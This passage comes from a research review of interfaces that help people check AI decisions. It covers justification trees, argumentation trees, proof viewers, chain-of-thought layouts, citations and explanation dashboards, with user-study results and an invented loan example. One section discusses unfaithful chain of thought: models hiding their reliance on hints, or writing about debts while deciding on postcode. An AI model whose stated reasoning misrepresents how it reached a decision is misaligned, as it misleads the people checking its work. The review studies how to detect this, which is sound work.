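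s(CASP) can print the result as plain text or as a web page with branches that open and close. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* has since applied it to legal rules.

The templates in that 2024 paper, like those in the heart failure program, are meant to let experts without a programming background read both the rules and the results. Arias and colleagues evaluated their trees on example programs and running times, which doesn't show whether a physician reading a tree would catch a wrong recommendation.

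### Answering "why not" and showing objections

*Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (Schulz and Toni, 2014) describes an invented eye doctor, Dr Smith, who plans laser surgery for Peter, a short-sighted student. Dr Smith's decision-support system instead recommends lenses implanted in the eye. The answer set includes the lenses and omits laser surgery without explanation, so Dr Smith cannot tell whether he or the system has missed something.

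Arias and colleagues ran the same program through s(CASP). The tree rules out laser surgery because Peter is short of money, a conclusion based on his being a student and the lack of evidence that his parents are rich. Dr Smith can identify the mistake here if he knows that they are rich.

Correcting it would not determine which treatment Peter gets. The program contains a second reason against laser surgery, that Peter is getting corrective lenses, but s(CASP) prints only one reason because one is enough. Adding rich parents to the program gives two answer sets, one with laser surgery and one with lenses. Similarly, if the lender also refused applicants with a recent missed payment, the loan officer might correct the car loan and get another refusal for a reason the first tree didn't show. s(CASP) can produce alternative trees for a conclusion one after another, and a lender would do well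 to offer them.

Schulz and Toni propose answering "why not" with an attack tree, which comes from argumentation theory. An argument is a conclusion together with the rules, facts and assumptions behind it. One argument attacks another if it contradicts one of the other's assumptions. The tree marks an argument "+" if it belongs to the accepted set and "−" if it does not. The tree lists every attack on an accepted argument beneath it, but needs only one accepted attack beneath a rejected argument, because one is enough to defeat it.

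Suppose the applicant's sister has signed as guarantor, but the lender ignores guarantors who are behind on their own loans:

```
+ Refuse: repayments are over the limit, assuming there is no guarantor
    − There is a guarantor: the applicant's sister has signed
        + The sister does not count: she is behind on her own loan
```

An ordinary justification tree might not mention the sister until several levels down. The attack tree puts the objection directly under the refusal and the reply beneath it, and an officer who knows that the sister has caught up can contest the reply. Some attack trees never end because two arguments attack each other and the branch keeps alternating between them, so an interface would have to detect the loop and stop. s(CASP) handles a similar kind of loop by printing "it is assumed that".

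For the out-of-date record, though, the attack tree would contain a single node, because the system can build attacks only from the rules and facts it has, and none of them suggests that the applicant paid off the car loan. To find the error, the officer would have to check the assumptions inside the argument for refusal. A designer who shows objections should therefore also list the assumptions that nothing attacks, since users could easily take an empty list of objections to mean that the argument is sound.

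### Layouts in Evonne and Evee

Much of the work on browsing such trees concerns ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that define terms by their relations to one another. Software can derive consequences from these definitions, and some are plainly wrong. For example, *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, used as test material the conclusion that amputating a finger is also amputating the whole hand. Someone maintaining a medical ontology needs to find the definitions responsible for such an error, much as the loan officer needs to find the bad entry.

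In *Evonne*, Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2022) describe a web application of the same name that displays the derivation as a tree by default. Buttons on each statement hide its support, reveal one more step or reveal the whole branch, and a small map shows the tree's overall shape. A vertical layout lists the statements and draws the inferences at the side, which leaves more room for long sentences.

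Evonne's third layout, called bidirectional, suits the loan case best. It starts by showing the conclusion and the source statements at the bottom of the tree, with all the steps between them collapsed into one node. Users can reveal those steps from either end. Without clicking, the officer would see the refusal next to the income, the new loan, all three record entries and the two kinds of missing evidence. This example has only 16 lines and could start fully open, but a tree built from 80 pages of guidelines would be too big for that.

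Evonne can also shorten proofs by omitting the proof of any statement that contains only terms the user has listed as familiar. In a test on 2,000 conclusions from SNOMED CT, a large medical ontology, this made 770 proofs smaller and reduced 91 of those to the conclusion alone. The test measured only proof size. Loan officers know what "existing payments" means, so they would probably list it as familiar, and the interface would then hide the branch with the car loan. Users still need to see the facts recorded under a familiar term, even if hiding its definition seems reasonable.

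Repeated branches also make a tree bulky. s(CASP) prints the support for a statement once and writes "justified above" wherever the statement recurs. In a tree that opens and closes, that support may be inside a closed branch, so the phrase should be a link that opens it. A graph avoids the repetition because several arrows can lead from one fact. *XAI-LAW* (2026), a tool for modelling legal decisions, offers both an indented tree explaining why one person is guilty of injuring another and a graph with facts as nodes and rules as arrows.

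*Advanced Proof Viewing in ProofTool* (2014) compared layouts for very large proofs against a list of criteria and favoured the sunburst, a circular layout, for seeing the overall structure and navigating it. The conventional layout was still better for reading formulas closely, so ProofTool offers the two together. A loan officer checking an entry also reads closely, and a picture of the whole structure would help mainly with finding the right branch.

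Evee brings similar proofs into Protégé, a widely used ontology editor, where users click a triangle beside a statement to open the steps behind it. It has several methods of generating proofs, some of which show every small step, while others remove one term at a time, which produces fewer but larger steps. In a comparison of two of these methods, the detailed proofs were 90% larger on average, but their individual steps were 10% less complex.

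For *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten people who often work with the logics behind ontologies. Each compared pairs of proofs in five tasks and said which was easier to understand.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term-removal proof or detailed proof | 6 | 1 | 3 |
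| Term-removal proofs from two different programs | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Small steps or a shorter term-removal proof (judged on the steps) | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Proof optimised for size or the original | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed proof or one optimised for size, where the detailed proof was shorter | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Participants agreed on which proof they preferred only when one was both shorter and simpler. Otherwise, some wanted easy steps even if the proof grew longer, while others wanted a short proof for the better overview, even if its steps were harder. Some also asked for a way to open the entire proof at once. Ten interviews are too few to show which preference is more common, but the disagreement is a good reason to let users change the level of detail. The participants were also specialists in logic, so loan officers may have different preferences.

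### Controlled comparisons of trees and text

*In the Head of the Beholder* reports four studies with 16, 101, 173 and 108 participants. In the first, Alrabbaa and colleagues showed students with some knowledge of logic four medical proofs, in long and short versions, as text and as trees. The students rated the short versions easier in both formats. In the second study, scores on a standard reasoning test predicted how well people handled proofs.

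*In the Hand of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2021) describes the third study, which is the most relevant to a tree that users open step by step. The 173 participants, recruited online, each saw an interactive tree, a static tree, an interactive text and a static text. The interactive tree started with only the conclusion visible. The interactive text started with the first assumption and added one sentence at a time. Participants then answered questions such as which statement could correctly replace a step in the proof.

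No format produced significantly better answers, but the average score was only 2.36 out of 12, and questions this hard might have hidden a real advantage for one format. Participants rated all four formats about equally after each proof. When they ranked the formats at the end, they tended to put trees above text, mainly because of those who had done well on the reasoning test. The fourth study used easier proofs and showed each person either trees or text, but the reasoning test no longer predicted performance, so the researchers did not make the comparison they had planned.

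Not all users prefer trees. *STL* (2023) compared text, trees and raw formulas for presenting formal specifications and found no significant difference in performance. Participants tended to prefer text, and they disagreed most about the tree, which some found the hardest format and others the easiest.

None of these experiments tested whether people notice a false fact at the bottom of a tree. The third study could not, because it used invented statements such as "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes". The researchers had switched to nonsense because some participants in the first study immediately spotted counter-intuitive statements without looking at the proof. That interfered with testing logical understanding, but a lender would want a loan officer to spot such statements. It suggests that experts may catch some errors just by reading the source statements, with the intermediate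 steps adding little. Alrabbaa and colleagues propose comparing full proofs with the source statements alone, and expect a larger effect than from comparing layouts. Until someone runs that experiment on experts with real errors to find, showing the source facts at the start looks like the safer choice.

### Unsound rules and models without rules

Clancey's 1983 criticism of MYCIN also applies to these trees. They show which rules the system used but not why anyone should believe them. In Peter's tree, the system rules out glasses because he cares about practicality, and it infers that he cares about practicality because he likes sport. The second inference is doubtful, since many people play sport in glasses, but the tree presents it like any other. Dr Smith would probably notice this, but a loan officer looking at the 45% limit has much less information with which to judge it.

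Some lines in a tree are not reasons. The branch against laser surgery lists Peter's short sight next to his lack of money, though short sight is no argument against the surgery. s(CASP)'s compiler adds this redundant condition to avoid unnecessary searching.

Recording the principles behind each rule, as in XPLAIN, would add another branch beneath it, so users could open the 45% limit to see the lender's default figures. Storing the plan separately, as in NEOMYCIN, would let an interface explain the order of work separately from the reasons for the conclusion. The templates in s(CASP) cannot replace recorded principles, because they translate a rule into English without adding any reason for it.

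A statistical model has no rules to display, so a designer who wants a tree has to fit one afterwards. AraucanaXAI, which the clinicians in Pavia saw, does this around a single case. Arias and colleagues hope to use s(CASP) on logic programs that other software has learned, and they cite a method by Shakerin and Gupta for fitting such programs to a statistical model. The resulting tree may look just like the loan tree above, but its branches belong to the fitted rules, which only approximate the model. (Drawing a language model's chain of thought as a graph raises a similar doubt about whether the steps produced the answer.)

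A fitted tree also goes no deeper than the model's inputs. If the lender's model receives existing payments as a single total, the lowest line will be something like "existing payments are above £580", with £700 as the applicant's value. The officer cannot open that line to see the car loan. To show the loan, the designer would have to link the £700 to the entries in the lender's record and show the date of each one.

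## Laying out a language model's reasoning and sources for checking

A language model can write out reasons for its conclusion, though it has no rules that a designer could arrange as a justification tree. Suppose the lender replaces its rule-based system with a language model that reads the whole application file and recommends refusing the loan. The model makes the recommendation itself, unlike a chatbot that answers questions about another model's prediction. The lender could show the loan officer the model's chain of thought, a graph or program that software builds from that text, or the sources the model cites.

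The chain of thought might be a paragraph explaining that the existing debts and the new loan would take 50% of the applicant's income. Software could turn the paragraph into a short program:

```
existing = 250 + 300 + 150        # £700
total = existing + 500            # £1,200
share = total / 2400              # 50%
refuse = share > 0.45             # yes
```

A citation beside the 250 could open the dated entry for the car loan in the record. But software can lay out only what the model wrote, so if the model gave only the £700 total, the car loan would not appear.

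Many users never see a model's original chain of thought. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). A summary can leave out the step that a user needs to question.

### One solution in four formats

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of a solution affects how well people find errors in it. They presented solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection in four formats. Plain text gave the problem, the steps as paragraphs and the answer. Stepwise text split the explanation into steps that users moved through with buttons. The code format turned each step into a line of pseudo-code. The graph format showed the given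 numbers, intermediate values and result as nodes, joined by arrows for the operations.

To keep the content the same in all four formats, the researchers first had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tag the given facts, reasoning steps, formulas, calculations, variables, final answer and any faulty step in each problem and solution. A language model then combined the tagged content with a fixed template for each format.

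One problem asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 tiles long. The tile count and size are facts, 10 × 6 = 60 inches is a calculation, and the width is a variable. The text format can include these in a sentence, the code format can have a line that assigns 60 to a variable, and the graph can have arrows from the count and the size to the width. If the tagged solution has the wrong width, all four formats show the same mistake.

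The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities, randomly assigned each to one format, and excluded four whose answer times were extremely short or long. The remaining 125 each reviewed ten solutions. One was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of planted error: calculation, counting, a wrong value taken from the problem, a contradictory step, a missing step, an invented fact, a unit conversion, a wrong operator or a wrong formula. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step.

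| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues call the first column the error detection rate, though it includes verdicts on the one correct solution. All three interactive formats scored statistically significantly higher than plain text on both accuracy measures, but their verdict scores did not differ significantly from one another. No pair of formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and times, which is very unlikely for three different measures and is probably a copying error. The separate comparisons with plain text don't have this problem.

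A participant who marked every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90% on verdicts, higher than any group's average. The faulty-step column is therefore better evidence, because marking every solution wrong would not locate the error. Each participant saw only one correct solution, so the experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms, which would matter to a lender whose system is usually right.

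The gain over plain text can't be credited to interactivity alone, because several features changed at once. All three interactive formats put the problem in a separate panel with a summary of its key figures, and gave each variable the same colour wherever it appeared. They also had playback controls, and two of them replaced prose with code or a graph. The summary panel may have produced most of the gain by making it easy to compare each step with the original figures, and a printed page could include it. Alrabbaa and colleagues compared static and interactive versions of the same trees and texts, and found no significant difference in performance. A similar comparison for these formats would need a static graph, and plain text with the summary panel added.

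Participants' ratings did not closely match their performance. They rated both stepwise and plain text low for understanding and finding errors, even though the stepwise group identified far more of the faulty steps.

### Errors of omission

The bathroom problem contains everything needed to check its solution, and an undergraduate could solve it without help. In the loan case, the arithmetic is correct, but the fault lies in something left out of the reasoning.

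Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Critical or Compliant?* that readers often miss omissions in a language model's reasoning. They showed each of 800 online workers a model's moral judgement of a pictured situation, along with its reasoning. They left some of the reasoning intact and edited the rest to contain one kind of error. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of cases when the reasoning contradicted itself, 66.3% when it included invented details and 39.4% when it left out an important premise or step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of cases where the researchers had found none, so some of their reports in the omission cases may have come from general suspicion. Omissions were also the most common error in the unedited reasoning of six models.

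These percentages come from lay readers judging moral questions, so they don't predict how often a physician would miss an omission. But they do suggest that a test built from wrong sums could make an interface look more effective than it is. Zhou and colleagues included missing steps among their nine errors, but a missing step in a sum often leaves a number unexplained, whereas there is no such gap when a model's reasoning omits whether the applicant has paid off the car loan.

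Park and colleagues found that confident phrases such as "without doubt" made participants less likely to report errors but had almost no effect on their agreement or stated trust.

Software can look for some omissions. *VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that rebuilds a medical model's reasoning as paths between concepts, such as a symptom and a disease. The tool compares these with reference paths from a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and their relations. It flags missing concepts, invalid relations and branches that cannot lead to the correct diagnosis. But it is meant for developers reviewing past test questions, and it builds the reference paths partly from the known correct answer, which a physician with a new patient does not have.

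### Readers who cannot check the steps

Palod and colleagues studied people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. They randomly assigned high school graduates to five groups of 25 and gave them difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
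|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% |
| Full chain of thought | 76.0% | 55.2% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 64.6% | 52.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

(The last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.) Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures only partly support this. The full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by two, and the two-point rise is too small to mean much with about 100 judgements per group. But the chain of thought did not help participants catch wrong answers, and they still accepted more than half of them. The summary, which is closest to what commercial products show, had little effect on acceptance of either right or wrong answers.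 Participants accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against.

### The radiology experiment

Radiologists can check a model's chain of thought about a scan against the scan itself. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists in the United States to four groups. Everyone diagnosed the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and typed their diagnoses in their own words.

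The 24 radiologists in the control group had no help from a language model. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was already an old model. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a second saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over control group | Wrong diagnoses followed |
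|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 30 | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges cover wrong diagnoses with correct explanations and wrong diagnoses with incorrect ones. Only the chain-of-thought group's gain over the control group was statistically significant, and its true size could be from 5.3 to 19.2 points. This group also outperformed the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points and the ranked-list group by 9.7.

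Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit to radiologists being better able to tell when GPT-4 was wrong. The last column supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw a chain of thought followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with little explanation. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses discourages physicians from thinking of a sixth.

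Part of the gain may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, so the experiment varied both at once. When the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the chain-of-thought group still did better. But when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the chain of thought had no significant effect. On those cases, the groups scored 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis. The researchers note that this comparison excludes the cases where the model's help made the most difference.

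The experiment is good evidence that radiologists diagnosed these cases more accurately with GPT-4's step-by-step output than with its ranked lists, but much weaker evidence that reading the steps helped them catch errors.

### Citations as a cue for trust

A citation should help users check an answer because it points to a source outside the model's own text. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines how physicians use citations. The researchers built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook in up to three rounds. CORA passes the ten best passages to a language model, which answers from them and lists the ones it used.

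Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed the original answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

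RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, which looks balanced. The balance disappears when the decisions are split by how the physician rated the citations:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR: switched to CORA's right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| RSR: kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

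Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 cases when they saw no support.

The published counts imply that CORA and the physician were both wrong at first in another 44 decisions, which RSR leaves out, and that none of these ended with the right answer. CORA was therefore wrong in 92 decisions in total, and physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of them, about a third.

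Relying on the citations was still a reasonable strategy. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found at least one supportive citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But a busy reader can mistake a passage for proof when it discusses the right disease and drug but doesn't establish the answer.

Chanda and colleagues did not randomise whether physicians received help, whether they saw citations or how good the citations were. Every physician answered alone and then with CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again. Physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have rated them more generously. The study therefore shows that physicians were more likely to defer to CORA when they judged a citation supportive, but not that the citation caused them to defer. The most worrying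 RSR is based on only 23 decisions, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

The researchers propose an experiment in which physicians would see right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages. This would show whether physicians defer to an answer just because it appears to be supported.

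The loan case has a different problem, because the citation would be accurate but the lender's record is out of date. It lists a car loan at £250 a month, so an officer who rated the entry as supporting the £700 would be right. The officer would miss the error if the interface asked only whether a source supports a statement. The interface should also show how old the source is and, where possible, whether anything has replaced it.

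### What physicians miss in a model's reasoning

In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to judge how language models work through a case. Six models and eight physicians questioned a simulated patient in nine cases, then gave a diagnosis and treatment plan. The researchers interviewed 11 other physicians about how they judged these analyses and had another 37 score and rank them. Those 37 ranked the two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, slightly above senior specialists, so the physicians' criticisms did not come from a low opinion of every model.

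Physicians complained most about how the models gathered evidence. One model suggested tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests. In a rare neurological case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a diagnosis that most other models missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support the conclusion. One interviewee said that patients "do not reveal all information at once", so a physician's questions show how the physician is thinking.

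They also found that the models missed clinical context and risk. For a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, one model recommended large volumes of fluid, which the patient's weakened heart could not have handled. Another model proposed high-dose diuretics for a severely malnourished patient with tuberculosis. Models also tended to list all possible treatments without prioritizing them.

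The rankings depended most on whether physicians considered an analysis acceptable in practice, including whether it was feasible and accounted for risk. The logic of the questioning mattered at least as much as the accuracy of the diagnosis. However, the 37 physicians had reference answers beside the analyses to help them spot mistakes. They would not have that help with a real patient.

Several of these complaints are about things the model left out, so laying out its reasoning more clearly would not reveal them. Xu and colleagues suggest that interfaces show separate indicators for the coherence of the reasoning and the completeness of the evidence, though they haven't tested this. For the second indicator, experts could list the facts that a sound conclusion requires, and the interface could mark each one the model never looked up. For a loan, the list could include whether each debt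 is still open, and the officer would see that the model hadn't checked this for the car loan.

### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

A chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer, though readers naturally assume it does. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when it carries the prompt's influence to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through a shortcut that the text doesn't show.

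To test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer, researchers often add a hint to the question, such as a claim that an expert favours option B. They then check whether the hint changes the answer and whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Reasoning models are generally more faithful than other language models, but far from perfect. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A good result on mathematics therefore doesn't show that the same model is faithful when it assesses loans.

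Even when the reasoning does affect the answer, readers may not be able to tell from its wording which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured each step's influence by having a model continue repeatedly from just before and just after the step, then comparing how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps both mentioned a possible earlier mistake. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the original answer, while the second increased it from about 52% to 94%.

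Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the influential steps from the text alone. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. Models trained for the task did reasonably well on wrong solutions but poorly on right ones. The experiments used small models and mostly mathematics problems, and they did not test human judges, so an expert might do better or worse. Still, a graph that draws every step as the same kind of box could mislead users about which steps mattered.

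Checking the displayed reasoning therefore tests the argument rather than the model, and that is often enough for a single decision. If the loan officer confirms every debt and the lender's rule applies, the refusal is justified however the model arrived at it. But a conclusion can be correct even when the argument for it is poor, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's neurological diagnosis was. A sound argument is also weak evidence of how the model will treat the next applicant. A model could refuse people partly because of their postcode but write only about their debts, and an officer checking the sums would find nothing wrong.

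To find out, the lender has to test the model's behaviour. *Position* (2026) describes a method that changes the factors given as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the stated reason for refusal is repayments of 50%, replacing £700 with £450 should lead to approval. The lender could also change only the postcode, which should make no difference.

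For a calculation this simple, the lender could avoid much of the problem by having the language model extract the figures from the file and the four-line program make the recommendation. The program on the screen would then be the one that produced the refusal, but it would still count the paid-off car loan.

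## Designing dashboards and what-if controls

Suppose the lender uses a statistical model instead, with explanations from several separate techniques. The designer could present them in an explanation dashboard, a screen that offers several kinds of explanation side by side or on separate tabs. The designer chooses the views in advance, whereas in a conversation the user has to ask for them.

### Reading the refused loan on a dashboard

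In this invented example, the model gives each application a refusal risk, and the system recommends refusal at 50% or more. The applicant with the out-of-date record gets 70%. The dashboard's main chart is a feature attribution, which starts from the average risk across past applications and shows how much each input raised or lowered this applicant's risk.

| Line of the chart | Applicant's value | Effect on refusal risk |
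|---|---|---|
| Average of past applications | | 30% |
| Debt ratio (repayments as a share of income) | 50% | +32 points |
| Missed payment in the past year | Yes | +12 points |
| Income | £2,400 a month | −4 points |
| This application | | 70% |

The SHAP technique produces charts like this one, in which the contributions always add up to the prediction:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i \qquad\qquad 70=30+32+12-4$$

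Here $\phi_0$ is the average and each $\phi_i$ is the contribution of one input.

The +12 compares the applicant with the average past applicant, but it is easy to misread as the amount the risk would fall without the missed payment. Suppose a missed payment adds 15 points to anyone's risk and one in five past applicants had missed one. Missed payments then account for 3 points of the 30% average (a fifth of 15), so this applicant's bar shows only the other 12. The bar for someone with no missed payments would show −3. Without the missed payment, this applicant's risk would be 55%, not 58%, and the system would still recommend refusal.

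A counterfactual explanation might read, "With existing debt payments of £520 a month or less, the recommendation would be to approve." At £520, the debt ratio is 42.5% and the risk is just under 50%. Reducing the payment on the new loan from £500 to £320 instead would work equally well because it gives the same ratio, so many dashboards list several counterfactuals.

The what-if control lets the loan officer try any value. If the officer replaces £700 with £450, the debt ratio falls to 39.6% and its bar shrinks from +32 to +4. The risk drops to 42%, and the recommendation changes to approval.

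The attribution correctly identifies the debt ratio as the main reason for the refusal, but it does not show that the ratio includes a paid-off car loan. The bar would be just as long if somebody had updated the record yesterday. The counterfactual does not show the error either. An officer who has no reason to type £450 into the what-if control might try a higher income or a smaller loan, learn a good deal about the model, and still refuse the applicant.

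The what-if control also changes only what the screen shows, so the officer still has to confirm that the applicant paid off the loan and get the record corrected.

### Four techniques and five kinds of user in IXAII

*IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) describes a prototype dashboard that combines four techniques. LIME and SHAP supply attributions, Anchors supplies short IF-THEN rules, and DiCE supplies counterfactuals. Users choose an explanation and then a format, such as text, a table or a chart. A built-in guide helps them find the technique that suits their question.

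IXAII offers recommended views for five groups: developers, business entities, regulators, users and the people affected by a decision. In lending, these might be the team that built the model, the lender's managers, the financial regulator, the loan officer and the applicant. A developer may want to see how the model behaves across all applications, while the loan officer has one application to decide.

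A separate tab shows the inputs with their possible ranges, the possible outcomes, and typical inputs for each outcome. This would help a loan officer notice that somebody had typed £70,000 instead of £700. It wouldn't reveal the out-of-date record, because £700 is an ordinary figure.

Speckmann and colleagues interviewed seven people who had tried the prototype: three experts with doctorates in information systems and four lay users. Their impressions were very positive. One lay user with no prior knowledge answered most of the exercise questions without help, though one expert thought lay users would need more context. Two experts wanted more ways for developers to explore the data. The researchers expect such an interface to help users spot unwanted behaviour such as bias, but the interviews did not test this. The prototype classified iris flowers from four petal and sepal measurements,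 a task chosen for its simplicity, so the interviewees did not have to judge any doubtful records.

### Experiments on interactivity

Interactive dashboards rest on the assumption that people learn more by changing things than by reading. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, found early support for it. They showed 199 online participants an algorithm that graded applicants to a master's programme from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Some participants could change any of an applicant's 15 attributes and watch the decision update, while others could only browse a fixed set of applicants. Half of each group also saw a bar chart of how the attributes added up to the decision, similar to the loan chart above. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

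Participants then answered 12 questions about the algorithm. For some questions, the researchers hid the names of attributes so that participants couldn't rely on common sense, such as the assumption that better grades help. The control group averaged 4.6 correct answers, and the group with both the interactive controls and the bar chart averaged 7.5. Overall, interactivity added about two correct answers and the bar chart about one. Participants with interactive versions took 4.75 minutes longer. Trust in the algorithm was about the same in every group.

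*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested whether interactive explanations improve decisions made with a model's help. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or identified people's professions from short biographies. Interactive explanations, including the option to change inputs and see the new prediction, did not improve the combined accuracy of person and model. However, participants in the reoffending tasks found the model's help more useful when the explanations were interactive.

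Liu and colleagues also looked at which inputs participants thought were important in the reoffending tasks. Participants with interactive explanations were more likely to focus on age and race and less likely to identify the inputs that mattered most statistically. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. One possible reason is that people use what-if controls to test factors they already suspect. A loan officer who believes young applicants are unreliable might change the applicant's age first and never try changing the debts. This part of the study was exploratory, so its findings are better treated as a warning than as an established effect.

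To study how people use different controls, Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, asked 24 people to work through mock-up explanations of a model that identifies birds in photographs. The mock-ups included static explanations and three interactive features. Filtering let users hide the less important parts of an explanation with a slider. Overlays named or located a part of the bird when the user pointed at it. Counterfactual editing let users change the bird's features, for example turning a red wing blue, and see the new prediction and explanation.

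Participants generally preferred overlays to both static explanations and counterfactual editing. Twelve said filtering made the explanations less overwhelming, and twelve found counterfactual editing overwhelming. The editor offered six features with two options each, or 64 possible birds, and a single edit could change several parts of the explanation. In 61 of 72 trials, participants dealt with this by making one edit at a time and undoing it before the next.

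Yet 20 of the 24 participants found the editing useful for understanding the model in general. Six had misread a static explanation and used the edits to work out what it meant. But the sessions were short, with about two minutes to explore each explanation, and ratings of how well participants understood the model did not differ significantly between the four presentations.

### Unequal information

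In many comparisons, including Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people with interactive versions could also get more information. They could raise one test score, leave the other 14 attributes alone and see exactly how that score affected the result. Participants browsing fixed profiles saw applicants who differed in several ways at once, and might never find two who differed only in that score. Because some of the questions were about the effect of changing one attribute, the interactive group may have done better because it had the relevant facts, not because finding them by hand helped people learn.

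The same problem would arise in a test of the loan dashboard. An officer with a what-if control can find out that payments of £600, £500 and £400 give risks of 59%, 48% and 36%, but an officer with a static chart of the 70% prediction can't. If the first officer understood the model better, the lender would not know whether this came from using the control or from seeing the three extra results, which a static page could also show.

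In 2026, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*. They gave 64 students in technical subjects ten cases and a button that generated ten counterfactuals at a time for any case. The inputs were labelled A to E, without any context, and the students had 30 minutes to work out which ones affected the outcome (A, B and C did). All the students could generate as many sets as they liked. For one group, the settings for how readily each input could change were fixed. For the second, the system varied them randomly. The third group controlled them with sliders and could exclude an input altogether.

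| Average result | Fixed settings | Settings varied by the system | Settings controlled by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand (higher is worse) | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

The differences in objective understanding could easily be due to chance. Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings but learned no more and felt they understood less. They were also more frustrated than either other group. Students with sliders excluded inputs more than twice as often as the system did in the second group, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to make the task manageable.

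The experiment does not rule out a benefit from what-if controls. Its sliders governed how the software searched for counterfactuals, which is harder to grasp than typing £450 in place of £700. The task was simple enough that most students scored well, leaving little room for improvement, and a modest effect could go undetected with about 21 students per group. The groups also saw somewhat different information, since students with fixed settings never saw counterfactuals that excluded an input. The fairest comparison is between the other two groups, where user control again increased frustration without improving understanding.

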